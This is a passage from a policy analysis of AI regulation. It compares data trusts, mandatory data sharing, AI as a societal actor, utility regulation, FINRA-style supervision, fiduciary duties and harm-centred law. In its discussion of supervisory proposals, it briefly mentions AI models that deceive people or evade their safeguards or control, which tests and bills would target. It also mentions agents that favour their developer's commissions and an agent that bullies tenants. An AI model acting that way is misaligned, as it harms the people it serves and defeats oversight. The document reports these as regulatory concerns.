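The Data Trusts Initiative, which funds pilots, says that before a data trust can work, people must have rights over data that a trustee can exercise for them. Those rights differ between countries and are weak in much of the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. European rights are stronger but harder to transfer to a trustee. Viljoen reports that many commentators thought the EU's Data Governance Act would breach fundamental rights by letting people transfer control that the law treats as inalienable.

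The early British trials avoided this problem by working mainly with organisations. In 2019 the Open Data Institute tested trusts for sharing wildlife recordings, data on food waste, and data on energy and parking in the London borough of Greenwich, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute found plenty of interest, but UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential* reports that trusts would also need governance that balanced accountability with timely decisions. Trusts are slow and expensive to copy because each would have to work out much of its own process, as Involve (2019) concluded after studying how the pilots might make decisions.

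Later pilots dealt with people. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) lists pilots for the fishing town of Brixham, a study of Scottish mothers and children, and patient records held by general practitioners (GPs). GP records were a sensitive subject. In 2021, after the government announced a plan to collect them centrally, more than a million people in England opted out of data sharing in one month, and the government postponed the plan.

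In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues consider making a GP data trust a charity. In English law a charitable trust serves a public purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so its trustees could take account of patients who never joined. That would partly answer the objection that a trust made up of people like Adam has no duty to people like Ben.

Other projects ended early or were more conventional than the proposals. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a "Civic Data Trust" for data it would collect in public spaces on Toronto's waterfront, including data about passersby, but abandoned the development in 2020. Duncan's example of a working data trust, the Johns Hopkins Medicine Data Trust, manages how a network of hospitals and clinics shares information, which is quite different from patients pooling their rights. Duncan also found only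 two data commons that aimed to give people collective control instead of serving research, and both seemed to have closed.

The Data Governance Act was supposed to help data intermediaries grow by making them neutral and trustworthy. By July 2025 only 24 had registered in the EU, eight of them Dutch, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025). Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes two Spanish intermediaries. One collects people's employment, tax and debt records so that financial firms can check them. The other connects organisations that hold health and economic data with those that want it. Neither negotiates on behalf of the people whose data it handles. The portal also describes DATALOG, a non-profit in Barcelona through which people can donate data for research on cities.

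EU governments blame the rules for the low numbers. The Council of the EU's May text calls them too strict for intermediaries to earn a sustainable income. It would make registration voluntary and let intermediaries sell other services without setting up a separate company. EDRi (2026) had already criticised the Commission's version of these changes, arguing that the package as a whole shifts control towards companies that hold data. Both could be right, because an intermediary that depends on data buyers for its income has less reason to be strict with them. Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

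Data trusts are more promising as a way to share data on good terms than as a way to withhold it, because sharing can be useful even when few people join. Medical researchers can learn a lot from 10,000 volunteers if they resemble other patients. But a trust that wanted to stop insurers from learning to recognise epilepsy would need almost every patient to join, because insurers could learn from the data of those who didn't.

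### Data as shared infrastructure

Mayer-Schönberger (2025), who teaches internet governance at Oxford, thinks the law should do less to help people withhold data and more to make companies share it. Better products attract more users, whose data improves the products further. Google, for example, trained its spellchecker on typing errors from billions of searches, data that no competitor had. Mayer-Schönberger argues that if a court broke up Meta, the same cycle would lead another large platform to take its place.

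He also doubts that rights or ownership can stop this. Few people use their data protection rights, since each person does the work while the benefits go to everyone. Ownership would mean negotiating licences, which is hardest for individuals and start-ups. A legal duty to give access would remove the negotiation and reward companies for using data well instead of hoarding it. Surveys suggest that companies never use at least 80% of the data they collect.

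He developed an earlier version of the idea with the journalist Thomas Ramge. Once a company's market share passed a threshold, perhaps 10%, it would have to give competitors an anonymised random sample of the data its users generate. The sample would grow with the company's market share. A regulator would enforce the duty, and neither the company nor its users could veto the sharing.

Parts of this are already law. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Mayer-Schönberger and the economist Justus Haucap drafted a "Data for All" proposal for Germany's Social Democrats in 2018, and Mayer-Schönberger's ideas influenced a change to German competition law that lets authorities compel access to data. His ideas also contributed to the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to share search data.

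Mayer-Schönberger gives two historical precedents. The US military provides GPS signals to everyone free of charge, and an industry has grown from them. In the 1950s an antitrust settlement required the telephone company AT&T to license its transistor patents for free, which helped to start Silicon Valley. Neither closely matches users' data, because GPS signals contain nothing about the people who receive them and a patent already publishes the invention. A mandate to share search records would make a company hand over information that nobody outside has seen and that may concern real people, which raises the privacy problems described earlier. Mayer-Schönberger's case is therefore strongest for non-personal data, which he emphasises himself.

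Bietti (2024), in *Data is Infrastructure*, also wants the law to look beyond individuals but thinks limited duties to share data don't go far enough. Companies seldom sell data. They use it internally to profile users, train models and make predictions, and it is inseparable from the chips, algorithms and interfaces around it. Someone who receives only the data may not be able to do much with it. Bietti wants public-interest regulation to cover the whole system and direct it towards public uses. Regulators would need powers over computing and models as well as data, and no current data law gives them that combination.

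Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that competition authorities are badly placed to do this at present because they mostly judge dominance one product or market at a time. The usual comparison is with public utilities such as electricity, where regulators make companies serve everyone on fair terms. Cohen finds in *Public Utility for What?* that this model deals well with access but is much less suited to questions about how companies get the data. For example, a utility that supplied models to everyone at a fair price could still have built them from the forum posts about epilepsy.

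Shared data may also mostly help companies that already have the most computing power. Kasy's formula for language models shows why. Suppose a law gave a small laboratory access to ten times as much text. The computation needed for training grows with model size times text, so a laboratory already using all its computing power could train on all the text only by making its model a tenth of the size. The part of the error that depends on text would fall by about 48%, but the part that depends on size would more than double. If the laboratory had balanced size and text well beforehand, its avoidable error would rise by more than a quarter. A company with spare computing power could train a larger model on the new text.

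The calculation covers general text for pre-training, where quantity matters. A small company that wants to build a search engine or detect tumours needs less computing power and can gain a lot from specialised records. Lawmakers can also exclude the largest companies. The Data Act already bars gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act from receiving data that users share with third parties. The Council's October position would let public bodies charge very large companies more for reusing public data, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

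Some economists and lawyers deny that data gives AI companies lasting power. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Antitrust and the Mirage of Data Dominance* calls fears of a data monopoly overstated and warns that early regulation could hold back innovation more than it protects competition. Bietti, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, has called concentration in AI "almost a certainty", but partly because of the computing power and chips that developers need. If computing power and chips are the main constraint, neither side has much reason to expect that requiring companies to share text would change who leads.

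### Data that models have already absorbed

Frontier developers have already trained on much of the public internet, so new rules on collection come too late for existing models. The proposals differ in what they could still achieve.

| Proposal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public control | A public body decides which purposes are acceptable | It can forbid uses of the model or order its deletion |
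| Commons, including Indigenous data | The community sets conditions or refuses | It controls only its own models, unless the law makes its conditions binding on others |
| Trusts and cooperatives | Trustees refuse or bargain for members | They can use members' existing rights, or contracts that require deletion after a breach |
| Mandatory access | Competitors receive the data too | It does nothing to the model unless the duty covers models |

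Te Hiku Media has run into this limit. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on data that included about 1,400 hours of Māori audio. Te Hiku had refused to release its own recordings openly, but that gave it no control over audio from other sources. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so even a court order against the company could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

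A data trust can object on behalf of all its members, which may make a developer take the objection more seriously, but it cannot remove what a model has learned any more reliably than one person can. It has more leverage over data the developer still needs. For example, a trust that holds hospital records can require in its contract that the developer delete any model trained in breach of the terms.

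Public control can do more because it can apply to what people do with a model. A legislature could forbid insurers to infer illnesses from letters, whichever model they used and wherever its training data came from. The ban would protect applicants who had never shared anything, and it would still apply if the model's weights were public. Regulators could detect violations by testing insurers' prices, without inspecting the model.

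A duty to share could extend to AI models. Nahles's idea of a time limit on exclusive data might become a rule that developers must open their models after some years. Developers cannot recall weights once they publish them, but a regulator could instead make them offer their models to competitors or researchers on fair terms while keeping the weights on their own computers. The OECD describes a range of arrangements for data and some AI models, from access for authorised users with approved purposes to fully open release.

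Purtova and Newell (2025) argue in *Against Data Fixation* that lawmakers should stop treating data as the thing to regulate, because this distracts them from what causes harm. They separate problems that come from what information means from problems that arise regardless of its meaning. The epilepsy tool could cause either kind. An insurer might raise the price because a letter reveals an illness, or its software might raise it because of word patterns that nobody at the insurer could interpret. A rule about how the insurer sets prices could deal with both, whereas a rule about the original forum posts does little in either case once a model is trained.

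## What other ways of framing AI systems and their developers have been proposed?

Lawmakers can regulate how an insurer sets prices without deciding what data is, but for many other rules they must decide what an AI system is and what kind of business its developer runs. Product law treats the system as a good and the developer as its manufacturer. Scholars, campaigners and AI executives have also proposed treating some systems as actors in their own right, treating AI as a utility, supervising developers as banks are supervised, or requiring developers to be loyal to users as doctors are to patients. Another approach starts from the interests that AI can damage, without classifying the system or its developer.

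### AI as a fourth actor in society

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think lawmakers fall into the "analogy trap" because a familiar category comes with ready-made rules. In American debates, the same large model is described as a general-purpose technology, which suggests leaving regulation to each sector; as critical infrastructure, which suggests testing it before release; and as a platform, which suggests applying competition and consumer law. Chinese policy mixes its categories similarly. In their view, all these categories hide the fact that some AI systems now exercise power themselves.

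They would therefore treat those systems as a fourth societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others must organise their behaviour around it and respond to its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Courts and officials came to treat corporations as parties for similar practical reasons, without believing that a company has a mind. A market does not qualify because it has no boundaries and no outputs that anyone could trace to it.

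Under this test, the same software can be a tool in one office and an actor in another. The epilepsy software is a tool if an insurer's clerks read every letter themselves and consult it as a second opinion. It is an actor if they have 90 seconds per applicant and need a manager's signature to depart from its price. On paper the clerk sets the price in both offices, so a rule that applies only to automated decisions may not cover the second. The proposal would close this gap in laws that assume a human decides.

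Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues sort power into five kinds, so that lawmakers can ask which actor is gaining which kind, and from whom.

| Kind of power | What it lets an actor do | How an AI system might exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Give or withhold money, work and resources | Set workers' pay, buy supplies |
| Epistemic | Control information and what counts as fact | Score people as risky or trustworthy |
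| Narrative | Shape how people interpret facts | Choose which news they see |
| Authoritative | Command because others accept its right to | Make diagnoses that doctors follow |
| Physical | Use or restrain force and movement | Control robots or infrastructure |

They think AI's power today is mainly epistemic and narrative. They also think its authority is fragile, because it depends on people assuming the system is neutral. Britain's welfare department used a fraud-detection system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result, because staff relied on the same system. Software cannot apologise and promise reform after such a failure, as a minister can.

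The proposed checks come from American constitutional design, which divides power between central and local bodies. Communities could veto an AI system after an impact assessment, people could override it in high-stakes decisions, and its authority to decide would expire unless someone renewed it. Central bodies could subpoena documents, and the law could bar AI from deciding criminal sentences or asylum claims, for example. Nearly all these checks bind the people and companies around the system. A subpoena goes to the insurer or the developer because software has no documents or money of its own.

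Critics could reply that the proposal's name does harm even if its checks are sensible, because calling a system an actor lets its makers blame it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade responsibility by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Full legal personhood would make this worse. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* points out that injured people could end up suing AI defendants that own nothing, while the companies that profit from those systems escape liability.

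An experiment with mock jurors gives the worry some support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. At first, participants could assign blame to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user, and the AI system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that a system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the blame again among the other three. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than only to the company.

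Suppose a victim loses $100,000 in a state where each defendant pays only for its own fault, and a juror first assigns 40% of the fault to the company, 20% to the user, 10% to the victim and 30% to the AI. If the AI's share all goes to the company, the company owes $70,000. If the juror splits that share equally, the company owes $50,000, the user owes $30,000, and the victim bears $20,000. If the user is a scammer who has disappeared, the victim then collects $50,000 instead of $70,000. In the few states that bar any claimant who is at all at fault, a juror who moves even 1% of the fault to a blameless victim defeats the claim.

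The participants blamed the AI even though no law called it an actor, so a change of label does not create the problem. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues described earlier, writing about AI in human terms also barely changed how readers ranked responsibility. Nobody has tested the effect of a statute that uses the word "actor", and short scenarios are a poor substitute for a trial with lawyers.

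Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that their claim is about how institutions behave and does not give AI legal personality. Legislators can also decide who can be assigned fault. Colorado's 2026 AI law, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite, divides fault in certain discrimination cases between developers and deployers and assigns none to the AI system. The experimenters suggest going further and making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's whole award. In the example with the vanished scammer, the victim could then collect $80,000 from the company.

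*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a narrower legal fiction that would let courts examine a system's conduct as evidence and trace the fault back to the people whose choices it carried out. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that tracing can fail, since an agent's owner may die or hide behind anonymous shell companies while the agent keeps working. It would then help if a court could act against the agent itself or an entity tied to it. Compulsory insurance could give that entity money to pay damages. This is a reason for a special rule on ownerless agents, but not for treating chatbots as persons, because the owners of the AI products that large companies sell today are easy to find.

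Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that their framing does not settle who is accountable when an AI-mediated decision causes harm, which is the question that matters most to an applicant who wants money back. They leave it to later work.

### AI as a utility or a public service

Utility law regulates companies that people depend on. An American electric company, for example, must serve everyone in its area, usually at prices that a state commission approves, and cannot cut off customers just because it dislikes them. Tejas Narechania of Berkeley and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt want to apply such rules to AI. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington* describes their antimonopoly approach as a combination of utility regulation, industrial policy and a "public option", a government service that people can choose instead of a private one.

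Some proposals cover the whole chain that produces AI, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, because a company that dominates one link can control the next. Regulators of railways and telephone networks have long used more than price control. They can require companies to treat customers equally, separate a network from the businesses that depend on it, and make a company get permission before it enters or leaves a market. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls this field the law of networks, platforms and utilities.

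In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. A competition authority could object only by showing that Anthropic was dominant and had abused its position, or that an agreement restrained trade. If Anthropic had a utility's duty to serve, it would have had to justify the decision to a regulator, without anyone having to prove a monopoly, and Windsurf's customers would have kept a service they relied on.

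The comparison is weakest on price control. Regulators usually let a utility recover its running costs plus a fair return on its invested capital. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this can reward companies for building too much. Suppose a regulator allows a return of 10% and a developer can raise money at 8%. Each additional $10 billion of data centres then earns it $200 million a year above its financing cost, whether or not customers need them. Price control of this kind would reward the expansion that critics of concentration want to slow. It also requires a stable service to price, but developers replace their leading models every few months.

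A duty to serve everyone can also conflict with safety, since a developer may have good reason to refuse a customer who seems to be planning a cyberattack.

Defenders of the utility approach can drop price control and keep the rest. Railways have to carry goods for everyone, but they may refuse badly packed explosives. A regulator could similarly require developers to publish their reasons for refusing service, apply them equally, and give customers notice before withdrawing a model. This would have helped Windsurf, but it offers little to the insurance applicants, because an insurer with a guaranteed supply of AI can scan their letters more reliably. It also doesn't change how the developer got its training data, an objection Cohen raised about utility law generally.

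A public option avoids the regulator's difficulties by leaving private companies alone and offering an alternative. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has given academic researchers access to computing power since 2024, and California plans CalCompute. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built a model, Apertus, and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights. They documented its training data and respected website owners' objections to crawling, even for text collected before the objection. A hospital can use Apertus without depending on a company's objectives, and a forum owner who objects to crawling has more influence over it than over most commercial models.

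Few governments will spend as much as the leading companies, so a public model will probably stay behind the frontier. That matters less for a hospital summarising notes than for a laboratory doing advanced research. A government that owns the model also decides which questions the model will answer. Supporters can reply that constitutions and public-records laws bind governments in ways they don't bind companies, though this protection depends on how well the courts enforce it.

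### Developers as supervised institutions

Demis Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms must join to deal with the public. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and fines them. Brokers and banks are inspected throughout the year, not only when they launch something.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. It would write the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, and signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable,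 a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. In an emergency, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

The proposal is meant to address the gap between company promises and the law. Statutes such as SB 53 let developers choose their own danger thresholds. Hassabis thinks tests may need to be rewritten every three months, which legislators cannot do. The slowdown clause could also reduce the antitrust problem with agreements to pause if it had the authority of a statute.

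The proposal quickly found support, including from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey (Fortune, 2026). By 20 July the Trump administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but the effort ran into difficulty, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

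The administration settled for a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 (summarised in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Each signatory promised controls on its models, an internal team and an independent outside auditor to check those controls, and a committee of its own board to read the reports and make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. After a further meeting, the companies agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and the committees meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). By Bovens's definition this is thin accountability, because the forum that judges each company is a committee of its own board.

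Industry money is the obvious problem with the FINRA model too. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the model to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this by giving public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who wrote the paper, warn that those members' conflicts of interest can change over time. The problem would be worse in AI because the industry has few firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so the average member supplies about 0.03% of the fees. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would cover 20% and could threaten to stop paying.

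Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think good design can deal with this. Neutral donors would pay for defining what "safe" means, industry would pay only for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. Developers would commit money and access to their models for several years in one agreement, so they could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would cover models they use only internally, which Hassabis's 30-day review before release would miss.

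Some of their other worries are harder to fix. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. Tests also saturate, and they describe a model on one day although developers keep changing it. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring instead of approving one version, and stating openly that early results are provisional.

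Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only with a public agency behind it, and history gives this some support. According to the Cato Institute (2026), gaps in the performance of FINRA's predecessor led Congress to expand the Securities and Exchange Commission's authority in 1975, and power moved from the private body to the agency. Supporters of a public AI agency can conclude that Congress should start with one, while opponents of regulation can conclude that a private AI body would become a government regulator without anyone having voted for that.

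Ramzanali and Lenhart want an expert agency that would do more than test models. They borrow the idea of technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make software harder to change, and argue that American technology policy has built up "regulatory debt". In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended that no one keep secret databases about people and that people be able to see and correct their records. Congress applied those principles to federal agencies the next year but not to companies. It later protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. Each narrow law left the rest of the market alone, and AI developers now draw on unregulated data, cloud services and app stores.

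A single regulator could see those connections. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024) adds that existing enforcers often know too little about digital companies, and that laws on particular services go out of date. The Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2026) counts more than 20 works that propose or analyse such an agency.

American courts may be the largest obstacle to an AI agency. *Research Agenda* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists recent changes in administrative law among the questions that the agency's designers still have to answer. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, and they have limited the fines that agencies can impose without a jury. A president may also be able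 to dismiss an agency's leaders more easily than before. An agency with a vague mandate over "AI" could therefore lose its first major court case, or serve the president instead of the public.

Congress can partly address this by writing the agency's powers into the statute and having the ordinary courts handle fines, but it cannot easily guarantee the agency's independence. A FINRA for AI would face the same difficulty, because its legal standing would also depend on the agency supervising it.

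Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block a model's release from the first day. But that power matters only if the conditions for using it can be met. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the draft bill Anthropic shared with lawmakers would let the government act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control, so fraud would not count.

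*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several competing private bodies to oversee AI developers, rather than rely on a single private or public one. A developer that chose to join one of these bodies and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which method of oversight works.

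That protection would be a strong incentive to join, but it would limit whom victims could sue. In the cloned-voice case, someone whose family paid a fake ransom could sue the scammer but no longer the certified developer. Competition could also lead the private bodies to offer lenient terms, though Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much more a certified developer would do than the threat of a lawsuit would have made it do anyway.

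### Developers as fiduciaries

Fiduciary law protects individuals who have to trust someone else, while a supervisor protects the public as a whole. Doctors, lawyers and trustees know more than the people they serve, who can't check their work or keep their own affairs private from them. The law therefore requires these professionals to act in the interests of the people they serve. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies hold a similar position and should owe their users similar duties.

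Balkin was thinking of American free-speech law, under which companies often argue that limits on their use of data restrict their speech. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can be punished, and few people call that censorship, because the restriction comes from the lawyer's relationship with the client. If online companies were also fiduciaries, a privacy law might survive a free-speech challenge.

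The duties are care, confidentiality and loyalty. Suppose the woman from the forum asks a chatbot which epilepsy drug has the fewest side effects. Care would require the developer to take reasonable steps to make the answer accurate. Confidentiality would stop it from passing her question to an insurer. Loyalty would forbid it from favouring a drug because the manufacturer had paid. American law now relies heavily on privacy policies, and a company that discloses such a practice in the small print may not be breaking the law, but a fiduciary cannot escape its main duties through disclosure.

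Loyalty matters more when AI acts for people as well as answering their questions. In an article discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher predict that shopping agents will decide which products and sellers people see and when they buy. A customer who sees only the final purchase can't tell whether the agent chose the best offer or the one that earned its developer a commission.

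Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), before Khan led the Federal Trade Commission. Their most serious objection is that a duty of loyalty conflicts with how the companies make money. A doctor can earn a good living by curing patients, but Facebook earned its money by keeping people on the site and selling advertisers access to them. A real duty of loyalty would therefore forbid much of what it did, while a weak one would legitimise whatever it allowed. Khan and Pozen also doubted that directors, who already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, could serve users too. They feared that legislators would adopt this mild reform instead of stronger ones, such as breaking up the companies.

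Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders, just as pollution law does. A legislature could also pass antitrust reforms. His reply addresses the conflict of duties better than the worry about vagueness. The Data Care Act, a 2018 Senate bill that would have imposed the three duties, never became law, so no court has had to decide which kinds of advertising are disloyal.

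Khan and Pozen's objection depends on how a company makes money, which varies among AI developers. Subscribers want good answers, and a developer that wants to keep them has a reason to provide those answers. Advertising changes this incentive, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Companion apps have a conflict of interest even without advertising, because lonely users who can't stop talking to the app keep subscribing. A duty of loyalty would fit Megan Garcia's complaint about Character.AI at least as well as product law does, because she objected that the company had designed its app to hold her son's attention.

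Balkin's version would not help the insurance applicants, because they never entrusted themselves to the software company. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would extend fiduciary duties to everyone a deployer's AI affects, but this creates a conflict that doctors rarely face. An insurer and an applicant want different prices, so the insurer cannot be loyal to both the applicant and its shareholders. A narrower duty not to exploit what applicants reveal by accident would make more sense. Loyalty to users can also harm outsiders, as when a landlord's AI agent bullies tenants, so fiduciary rules need limits, like the rule that a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud.

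### Starting from the harm

The remaining approach starts with the harm and then considers its cause. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by a legal scholar, begins with interests that the law already protects or could protect. It lists privacy, autonomy (which covers manipulation and unhealthy dependence), equality, and safety, including psychological safety, and says there may be others. Legislators would then write duties for every system, organisation and person that can damage one of these interests.

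Starting from the harm is meant to close gaps in American AI law, which has developed around particular technologies. Deepfakes, companion chatbots and frontier models have separate rules, and no rule covers a harm that falls between them. This approach also removes the incentive to redesign a product to escape a legal category, because the outcome no longer depends on the category.

American health insurance shows how such a rule can work. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has barred most health plans from charging people more because of their medical history. An insurer that charged an applicant more for having epilepsy would break the rule whether it learned of the condition from a doctor, a questionnaire or a language model, so Congress did not have to foresee language models. Life insurers can generally still charge more, because Congress did not extend the rule to them.

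The Take It Down Act of 2025 partly fits this approach, although the Newswire article classes it with technology-specific rules. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, whether a camera or an AI produced them, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But its duties fall on those who publish and host the images, so a company whose software generates them can stay outside the act. A law that starts from one harm may therefore not reach everyone who contributed to it.

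Engineers can learn very little about what to build from a list of interests. "Protect autonomy" is no more precise than the AI Act's "acceptable" level of risk. The interests also conflict. For example, a company that wants to check whether its hiring software treats people with epilepsy equally has to know which applicants have epilepsy, which intrudes on their privacy. And the law has to apply before anyone is harmed when the harm might be a pandemic.

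Supporters can answer that legislators may write precise duties for known dangers and keep a general duty as a backstop, much as Cofone proposes. The approach can also cover pandemic prevention, because safety is one of the interests it protects and a duty to prevent harm can apply before anyone is hurt. But adding precise duties makes the approach less simple. For catastrophic risks, lawmakers would again need to decide which models to test and whether a body like FINRA, an agency or Ball's competing bodies should test them.

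### The four questions again

The proposals differ most in whether an individual can bring a claim. Only the fiduciary and harm-centred approaches clearly let a private person do so, and of the two, only the harm-centred approach would cover an insurance applicant who never used the AI. The table lists the two versions of public-service AI separately, and also the two main kinds of supervisor, because the entries differ within each pair.

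| Framing | Who holds the claim? | What counts as harm? | Who must answer? | What is the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth societal actor | Affected communities, oversight bodies | Power that other actors cannot check | Mainly deployers; compensation left open | Vetoes, human override, expiry dates, banned uses |
| Utility | Customers, usually through a regulator | Refusal, unequal terms, sudden withdrawal | Developers, cloud and chip companies | A duty to serve; separation of businesses |
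| Public option | Nobody in particular; voters set its aims | Dependence on private suppliers | The government that runs it | An alternative service |
| FINRA-style body | The body, under an agency's supervision | Dangerous capabilities | Frontier developers | Repairs before release; exclusion from the market |
| Expert agency | The agency, for the public | Unsafe models, market power, misuse of data | AI and other technology companies | Binding rules, orders, penalties |
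| Fiduciary | The user | Careless, indiscreet or disloyal treatment | The company the user relies on | Compensation, surrender of profits |
| Harm-centred law | Anyone whose protected interest suffers | Damage to privacy, autonomy, equality or safety | Whoever caused the harm or had a duty to prevent it | Compensation, court orders, preventive duties |
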